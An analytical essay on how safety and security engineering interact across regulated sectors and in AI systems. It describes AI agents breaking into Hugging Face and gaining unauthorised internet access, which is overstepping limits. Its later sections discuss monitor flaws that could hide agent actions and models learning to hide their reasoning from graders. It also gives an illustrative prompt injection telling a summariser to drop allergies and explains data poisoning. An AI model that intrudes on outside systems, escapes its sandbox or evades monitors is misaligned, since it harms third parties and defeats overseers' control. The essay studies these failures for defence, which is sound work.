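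Aircraft manufacturers follow ARP4754B (2023) for developing aircraft and their systems, and DO-326A (2014) for security that affects airworthiness. Safety engineers classify possible failures by severity, up to catastrophic, and security engineers use those classes to judge how bad a successful attack would be. If the safety engineers missed a harm, the security engineers have no severity class for it. Attaching attacks to a finished fault tree has the same weakness.

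Medical guidance is the most specific about what the safety and security teams should report to each other. AAMI TIR57 (2016) places a security risk process beside the safety process in ISO 14971 (2019) and connects them in three places. The security team reports security risks that could affect safety, such as a forged dose command to the hospital pump, and security controls that could affect safety, such as a pump certificate that can expire overnight. The safety team reports safety controls that could affect security, such as an emergency override on the pump that an intruder could use.

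The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects evidence of joint safety and security work before a medical device goes on sale. In guidance finalised in June 2025, it treats security and safety risk management as separate but connected processes and asks for a threat model and a security risk management report. The guidance isn't binding, but since March 2023 American law has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. Regulators receive more documentation before sale for medical devices than for products in the other four sectors.

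### The American nuclear rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standard for the design of nuclear plants, SSR-2/1 (2016), requires that safety and security measures not compromise one another. The agency doesn't license power plants, so national regulators have to turn this into enforceable duties.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) made analysis of the safety-security interface a legal duty. Under the resulting rule, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58), a reactor operator must "assess and manage" possible adverse effects on safety and security before changing the plant's configuration, conditions or security. The assessment must include the site's emergency plan.

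The rule covers emergent activities, such as an unexpected repair, as well as planned ones. Its examples include physical modifications, new procedures, maintenance, restrictions on access, and changes to what operators do or where guards stand. The last paragraph of FindLaw's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* requires the operator to respond to a potential conflict by informing the appropriate staff and taking compensatory or mitigating action to maintain both safety and security.

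An invented example shows why the duty has to cover both the effects of security on safety and the effects of safety on security. Guards at a plant want a locked gate in a corridor to slow intruders. In an emergency, a worker has to reach a valve beyond the gate within 12 minutes. The walk takes 10 minutes and unlocking the gate takes three, so the worker would arrive a minute late. The plant could move the gate or fit a faster lock, and then check how much the gate would still delay an intruder.

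In the second, a plant has two cooling pumps in separate rooms and needs only one of them. A saboteur normally has to reach both rooms, but only one when engineers take the other pump away for repair. The safety team may accept a three-day repair because the remaining pump is unlikely to break down in that time, but a saboteur who knows the repair schedule could attack during those three days. The plant could post a guard outside the remaining pump until the repair is finished. An analysis from when the plant was designed might well have missed this weakness, since it exists only during the repair.

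The rule doesn't define the "appropriate" staff, name a method of analysis or specify what to do when every option harms either safety or security. The commission put its advice on methods in a separate document, Regulatory Guide 5.74.

### The proposal to shorten it

The rule may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and to respond to credible risks. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which the commission published on 26 June, would replace 73.58 with a single sentence in 73.55.

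| Duty | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and manage adverse effects before a change | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Include emergent work, maintenance and the other listed activities | Yes | No list |
| Tell appropriate staff about potential conflicts | Yes | Not stated |
| Take compensatory or mitigating action | Yes | Not stated separately |
| Audit interface activities as part of security reviews | Every 24 months | As often as their significance to safety warrants |

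The commission says the old text contains detail better suited to guidance. This has some merit, since an operator can hardly manage a conflict without telling the people it affects. But guidance is voluntary. An inspector who finds that the guards were never told about a pump repair can currently cite a specific duty that the operator failed to perform. Under the new text, the inspector would have to argue that the operator hadn't "managed" the risk. Without the list, an operator could also claim that a short repair isn't a change to the plant.

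For sites that hold nuclear material of "moderate strategic significance", other than protected reactor sites, the same proposal would require licensees to assess changes and also to communicate potential conflicts among safety, security and material accounting. If the duty to communicate conflicts belongs in the rule for those sites, it's hard to see why it is too detailed for a reactor.

The commission estimates that the proposal would save industry and the regulator between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That estimate covers the whole proposal, which would also change drug testing, training and the minimum number of armed responders, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the interface rule.

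The proposed section 73.55 settles who decides in one kind of conflict. A plant may suspend a security measure in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within its licence conditions is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, or the equivalent at some newer reactors, must approve the suspension first. In severe weather, the plant may also suspend measures to protect its guards, but the approver then needs input from a security supervisor or manager. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit and report what it did. This procedure is clearer than anything in the automotive standards, and it is possible because a reactor always has an identifiable person in charge.

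Public comments closed on 27 July. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, operators must still follow 73.58.

### Why the disciplines clash, according to the IET

The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported, offers engineers more help with the exchange between safety and security. It applies to any industry with safety-related digital systems. The Safety-Critical Systems Club later built on the code's technical principles.

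The code starts with ten reasons why the two disciplines have trouble working together.

| Source of difficulty | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | British law requires employers to reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but no published guidance explained how to demonstrate this for cyberattacks |
| Objectives | Encryption protects a command but may delay it or fail |
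| Language | The teams use the same word with different meanings |
| Perspective | Security engineers imagine what an attacker would do, while safety engineers study how functions fail |
| Measuring likelihood | Safety engineers are used to numbers, which are hard to justify for software and attacks |
| System boundary | Remote maintenance, suppliers and devices added by an intruder may all belong in the analysis |
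| Changing likelihood | An attack that once needed a government's resources can become available to amateurs |
| Maintenance | Security calls for an immediate fix, and safety for a carefully considered one |
| Ideas of risk | A simple grid of severity and likelihood can't easily represent both kinds of risk |
| Controls | Safety engineers often treat controls as independent, but an attacker may defeat several in sequence |

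Several of these overlap with the four differences that Johnson and colleagues found by comparing standards. The Institution of Engineering and Technology calls the conflict in the second row "perceived" because both teams want a system that works. But it acknowledges that some conflicts have no acceptable trade-off and require a wider redesign, which may raise the cost or remove a function.

The last row also explains why the code rejects treating security as a protective shell that a company can add around a finished system. Software updates and suppliers' connections pass through such a shell.

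### Fifteen principles and how to recognise them

The code sets out 15 shared principles to address these difficulties. Seven concern management: board-level accountability, governance, effective management systems, independent assurance, culture, competence and the supply chain.

The other eight are technical. Engineers should define the system's boundary, coordinate safety and security within one engineering process, and match their effort to the potential harm. Each discipline's assessment should inform the other's, and the search for risks should cover both. The architecture should resist faults and attacks. The company should justify the remaining risks and keep doing all this throughout the system's life. The code's position is close to Johnson and Kelly's because it doesn't call for a complete merger of the disciplines.

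An annex pairs the principles with indicators that organisations can use to assess their own practice. The discussion of the management principles already gives a good idea of what to look for.

| Principle | Good practice | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The board delegates responsibility traceably and asks for regular reports that include bad news | The two risks first come together at a level too senior to understand the details |
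| Governance | Staff know how to escalate a conflict they can't resolve | The IT director doesn't realise that the security of factory equipment is part of the job |
| Independent assurance | One team of assessors has expertise in both fields | Separate safety and security assessors never talk to each other |
| Culture | Investigators try to prevent the next failure | Staff hide problems because they expect blame |
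| Competence | A security engineer joins the HAZOP, and a safety engineer joins the security review | The company expects to find every necessary skill in one person |
| Supply chain | The company keeps enough expertise to judge outside advice | It assumes that a supplier has taken over its accountability |

These indicators are useful because an outsider can check many of them. For example, an auditor can read the minutes of a HAZOP to see whether a security engineer attended. But attendance doesn't prove that the engineer had time to prepare or that anyone listened, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology itself warns that ticking boxes can make a company overconfident.

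The code also assigns decisions more clearly than most standards do. The board sets the policies and remains accountable. The organisation then sets up a process for finding and resolving conflicts between safety and security, with criteria for escalating disputes. Where the IT director doesn't understand industrial equipment, the code suggests making the operations director responsible for its security. This might help the hospital decide about its urgent pump patch, since the person deciding would also know whether enough nurses are available to set the doses by hand.

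A company has to choose its methods from a separate annex of techniques and justify its choice. The code isn't a way to comply with any regulation, and a car maker would still need something like the seven steps of PAS 11281 to organise the analysis.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon address the problem through requirements on the product instead of the teams. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027. One of its essential requirements, section 1.1.9 of Annex III ("Protection against corruption"), covers both accidental and intentional corruption, so a manufacturer can't ignore a danger on the grounds that only an attacker would cause it.

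For the warehouse robot, the requirement has three main consequences:

- Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical to the robot's compliance with the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against corruption.
- The robot must collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate intervention in that software.

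A related section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The manufacturer must therefore decide which attacks are reasonably foreseeable, much as it would when describing the attacker for its safety case.

The manufacturer could also use the record of interventions to tell when its trials no longer apply to the robot's software. But the regulation doesn't require the security team to inform the safety team when such an entry appears. It requires a protected machine and technical documentation showing that the machine is protected, and the manufacturer has to arrange the communication between the teams needed to meet those requirements.

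### Do the rules change what people do?

The automotive standards and the American nuclear rule require safety and security teams to exchange information but don't specify how. The nuclear rule does require the exchange to happen before a change is made, which gives an inspector something to check. If the commission's proposal is adopted, the exchange will only be implied. TIR57 specifies what the teams should pass to each other, but leaves them to do what is often the difficult part, working out whether a security control affects safety.

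Some of this vagueness is sensible. A rule requiring a particular diagram would suit some companies badly and soon be out of date. Regulators also can't prescribe a good method until someone has shown which methods are good, and in 2020 the Institution of Engineering and Technology judged that the standards were not yet mature enough to give detailed guidance on how the disciplines should interact.

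There is very little evidence that the rules change practice. The IET based its recommendations on its committees' experience and a study of the literature, not on a comparison of companies that did and didn't follow them. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained why it wanted to remove 73.58, it didn't say how many conflicts operators had found because of the rule or how many they had missed. Companies clearly do write the documents that the rules require, and an FDA reviewer can at least see when a threat model omits an obvious attack, but the manufacturer may have written the threat model after finishing the design.

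The interviews by Mohamad and colleagues give some reason for caution, since the companies that overlooked usable security evidence were in the automotive and medical sectors, which have some of the most explicit standards. The study didn't compare them with companies not subject to those standards, so their practice might have been worse without any rules.

The nuclear proposal could provide a better test. Operators have worked under the current rule for years, and some will have records of the conflicts they found before making changes. If the shorter rule takes effect, researchers could compare those records with later ones from the same plants. They would also need to check the plants' repairs and modifications, because a fall in recorded conflicts could mean that there were fewer conflicts or that people had stopped looking for them.

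## What changes when the system contains AI?

Programmers can write a rule that stops a warehouse robot when its laser scanner detects something close by, but nobody can write a similar rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Makers of self-driving cars therefore use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. The finished system contains no definition of a pedestrian that an engineer could read and check, so it is hard to predict which images it will get wrong or, after an accident, to tell whether somebody caused the error deliberately.

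### One missed pedestrian, three possible causes

Suppose a self-driving car doesn't detect a man crossing the road and keeps going. The hazard is the same whatever caused the mistake, but the tests and repairs depend on the cause.

| | Glare | Crafted pattern | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Low sun washed out the image | Somebody put up a sign with a pattern that makes the system overlook people nearby | Somebody added false examples, so the system learned to ignore people with a certain feature |
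| How to test for it | Drive at different times of day and in different weather | Have specialists search for patterns that work, and let them adapt | Find out who could have altered the data, and look for suspicious examples |
| How to repair it | Train on more images with glare, or add a sensor that sunlight doesn't affect | Train on known patterns, and expect new ones | Remove the false examples and train the system again |

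Ordinary test drives mostly measure the risk from glare, for the same reason that 3,000 trials of the warehouse robot didn't cover a saboteur.

A repair for one cause can make another worse. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks, may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose this training cuts the success rate of crafted patterns from 60% to 20%, but the car now misses two ordinary pedestrians in 10,000 instead of one. If *q* is the fraction of encounters that involve a crafted pattern, the training prevents more misses than it causes when

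0.4 × q > 0.0001 × (1 − q)

or when *q* is above about one in 4,000. Nobody knows *q* for a real city, and one person with a box of stickers could change it overnight.

The maker could avoid some of this difficulty with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the cause. For example, the car could brake whenever its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detects an obstacle that the camera system has missed. However, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher point out in *Impact of security on safety* that the parts without machine learning are also open to attack. A study confined to the learned components would miss such attacks. On the self-driving golf cart, for example, false data sent to the component that sets the target speed could make the cart crash into obstacles that the lidar had already detected.

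Bloomfield and colleagues expect some developers to get an autonomous vehicle working first and add assurance and security later. They recommend checking at the start whether this is feasible. It may not be for a learned component, because a developer who didn't record where the training images came from may be unable to find out years later.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Failing to detect a pedestrian is an inadequate output whether or not an attacker caused it, but an engineer could work through all three categories without looking for an attacker. A car maker would still need ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, for that.

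### From weakness to harm

Poisoning exploits a weakness in how a developer obtains training data. For example, if anyone can edit a public collection of pictures, an attacker can add false examples. A system trained on them learns a false connection but still passes its tests, because the test pictures rarely contain the feature the attacker chose. The harm comes later, when a person with that feature steps into the road. Deleting the false pictures doesn't repair the system, which has already learned from them.

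The same thing can happen without an attacker, for instance if a tired contractor mislabels a batch of pictures. A developer's own AI can also produce bad data. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a news report in Chinese, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should be able to trace every later use of output from a misaligned model (one that acts in ways its developers didn't intend), such as generating training data or grading other models. The records needed for this would also be useful after poisoning.

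Hidden instructions exploit a different weakness. A language model receives both its instructions and the text it is working on as words, and may confuse the two. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise letters from other doctors, and somebody hides a sentence in a letter telling the model to leave out the patient's allergies. The summary looks complete, so a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

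Lin and colleagues classify this attack, known as prompt injection, as a security breach. But they treat a model being overly trusting, which makes it easier to manipulate, as a safety weakness. They describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a safety flaw and the repair introduces a new safety or security problem. For example, if the hospital made its model ignore every sentence that looked like an instruction, the model might drop the line "Do not give penicillin". It would be better to display the allergies from the patient's own record beside every summary. This protects the patient both from a hidden instruction and from a model that omits the allergy by mistake.

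### Searching for attacks on medical AI

Medical AI poses another problem for its makers because it often takes data from other companies' equipment. An app that recommends insulin doses may work with several brands of glucose meter, which patients connect themselves. If a meter accepts false readings, the app can recommend a dangerous dose even if the app is secure. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses STPA-Sec to find such routes to harm. The program looks for false data that reach a model in use, so it doesn't cover poisoned training data.

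An analyst gives SAMD four inputs:

- a control structure that shows the device, the equipment connected to it, and the flow of data and commands
- a description of what the device does
- the type of machine learning it uses, with the known weaknesses of that type
- the usual stages of an attack that inserts false data.

The program first extracts the names of technologies, such as Bluetooth, from the device's documents. It then searches a public database for the ten most recent vulnerabilities in each technology, and a language model selects those that could let an attacker insert false data. Finally, a language model describes how an attack might proceed, from gathering information to the effect on the patient.

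Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five products cleared by the FDA. One recommends insulin doses, and another measures bone density from CT scans. The others detect eye disease in people with diabetes, assess embryos for fertility treatment, and measure a patient's pulse and breathing from video.

| Task | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the technologies named in the documents | Found all 30 | The researchers |
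| Select relevant vulnerabilities | Selected 57 out of 165, of which 36 were relevant | The researchers |
| Describe an attack for each relevant vulnerability | 32 of 36 descriptions were correct | Two other language models |

Hallajiyan and colleagues report a higher figure for the last task, 95.3%, because they averaged the scores of the five products. Four products scored 100%, and the eye disease product, which accounted for nearly half the descriptions, scored 76.5%. Counting every description equally gives 89%.

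More than a third of the vulnerabilities that SAMD selected were false alarms. To see whether it had also missed any, the researchers checked 22 of the 108 that it had rejected and found none that were relevant. But if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. SAMD also retrieved only the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology, so it never assessed older ones. Its list of technologies was incomplete too, because it came from public documents and manufacturers keep some technologies confidential.

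The comparisons are weaker than the tests. On five sample attacks, one per product, GPT-4o got 96.2% of the steps right, GPT-4 got 94.4% and Llama 3 got 93.6%. These scores are too close to rank the models on so few examples. One example also pairs Linux with BlueKeep, a vulnerability that affects Windows. All three models are now old, so a current model might do better.

Nobody compared SAMD's findings with those of human analysts. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would need five and a half hours to analyze the eye disease product, though their own figures for the time per vulnerability imply nearly nine. They say that SAMD took about three minutes, but they recommend that a person review the results. At two minutes for each of the 22 vulnerabilities SAMD selected for this product, checking the selection alone would take another 44 minutes.

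SAMD also leaves out some dangers to patients. It instructs the language model to reject vulnerabilities that only interrupt a service. But if an attacker stops new readings from reaching an insulin app, the app might recommend a dose based on an old one, much as flooding the hospital pump with traffic could block an order to lower the rate. SAMD omits accidental causes too, although Hallajiyan and colleagues mention that electromagnetic interference can affect glucose meters. A manufacturer could use the same control structure to study both attacks and accidents, since the app will make the same mistake whether an intruder or a nearby phone distorted the reading.

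### When the AI system is the intruder

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can run programs or use websites without a person approving every action. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

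Journalists have described the Hugging Face incident in the language of both safety and security. ABC News titled a 2026 report *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* refers to "security incidents caused by misaligned AI agents".

Both descriptions are reasonable. Hugging Face suffered a security breach, because an intruder got into its computers. OpenAI's system caused harm the company didn't intend, which is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. Whether the incident was also an "intentional attack" depends on whether an agent can have intentions, but waiting to settle that question would delay a company's security response.

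Classifying the incident by the direction of harm also gives two answers, but here they differ because they refer to different systems. The harm came from outside if the system is Hugging Face's network, and went outwards if it is OpenAI's agent. In the SEMA framework, Hugging Face's problem was one of defence or robustness, while OpenAI's was one of safeguards or containment ability. People who discuss such an incident should therefore say whose system they mean.

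The two companies also had different work to do. Hugging Face had to close the route the agents had used, as it would after any intrusion, while OpenAI had to find out why its agents had looked for a way in. Each may need the other's evidence, because the victim's logs show what the agents reached and the developer's records show what they were trying to do. Exchanging that evidence is a synchronisation point between two companies, which they can't easily arrange in advance because the developer doesn't know which company its agents will attack. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

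### Safeguards that depend on each other

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened three safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, security limits what a model can reach, and monitoring helps staff detect and respond to problems. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

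A sandbox, the restricted environment in which an AI agent runs, protects the outside world from the system, which is the reverse of what a firewall usually does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

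Using alignment, a sandbox and a monitor together is sensible, but these safeguards are not independent. A misaligned agent may search for gaps in its sandbox and ways around the monitor, which a well-aligned agent has little reason to do. Misalignment therefore makes the sandbox and monitor necessary, but it can also make them more likely to fail. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

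In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In a fault tree, this incident has a minimal cut set of two events: the accidental configuration error and the model's exploitation of it.

Agents that work for longer also have more chances to do something wrong, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. The probability that it does so at least once is

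100 steps: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

10,000 steps: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A test with short tasks could make this agent look safe. The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, so it may understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying new approaches after each failure. When OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, it observed failures that its earlier evaluations hadn't captured. It paused access and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

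OpenAI has also used teams of agents to try to break out of its own sandboxes. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but nobody knew at the time that it created a security vulnerability, and they didn't release a new version.

### The European code

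Developers of the most advanced AI models can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments for safety and security mitigations. A developer describes both in one framework and in one report for each model, and decides whether the model's "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm to society) are acceptable overall.

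The security commitment concerns unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release and theft. These affect safety because a thief can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The chapter is thus a form of security-informed safety. It keeps safety and security measures separate, but the final judgement is about one kind of risk, so a developer has to explain how a security weakness would affect the safety argument.

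In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had published a document on how its "safety and security practices" align with the code and a Californian law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these risk processes to the company's released models and to some internal uses, where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a framework written mainly for released models would fit that incident poorly.

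### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI's September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, deals with an earlier stage. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

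Safety cases usually concern a finished product. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply them to deployment, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) also apply them to development or training. A case for training is harder to keep valid because training changes the system the case describes. A test result from Monday may not apply to Friday's model, even if nobody has changed the code or discovered a new attack.

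OpenAI's technical guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include checking training data, testing the sandbox with versions of the model from the training run itself, and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. One guideline prevents a conflict between two of the safeguards by keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model that loses marks for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it from the monitors.

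The procedures resemble some of those for defeaters. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. It should also tell affected third parties as soon as possible after a serious incident.

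These guidelines keep different safeguards under different headings, but don't divide the case into a safety claim and a security claim. A developer could do so like this:

- Safety claim: training doesn't reward the model for unauthorised actions.
- Security claim: a model that attempts such actions can't reach any outside system.
- Interaction claim: the model can't hide or alter the evidence for the other two claims, and repairs to one safeguard don't weaken another.

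Separating the security claim from the alignment claim lets engineers test each on the assumption that the other is false. If the only evidence for the sandbox is that no model has tried to escape, the security claim depends on alignment and adds almost nothing to it. Engineers need evidence from models that tried hard to escape.

Another gap is in who has authority over the run. Reports of the proposal list a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers, but no head of security, even though a new vulnerability can stop the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, separately objects that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked escape is evidence against the safety claim even though it is a success for the security team. thezvi thinks the proposal would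 be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Outside reviewers may make the claims more precise. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments that would complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions:

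1. Training didn't encourage it.
2. Demanding tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect what readers can judge. thezvi also complains that the assessors won't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

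The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If the monitors have a 90% chance of detecting an attempt at subversion, a clean record is ten times as likely for a model that made no attempt as for one that made a single attempt. If the chance is 50%, a clean record is only twice as likely. A flaw that lets agents switch off the monitoring for hundreds of actions would therefore weaken the safety claim even if no agent had ever used it.
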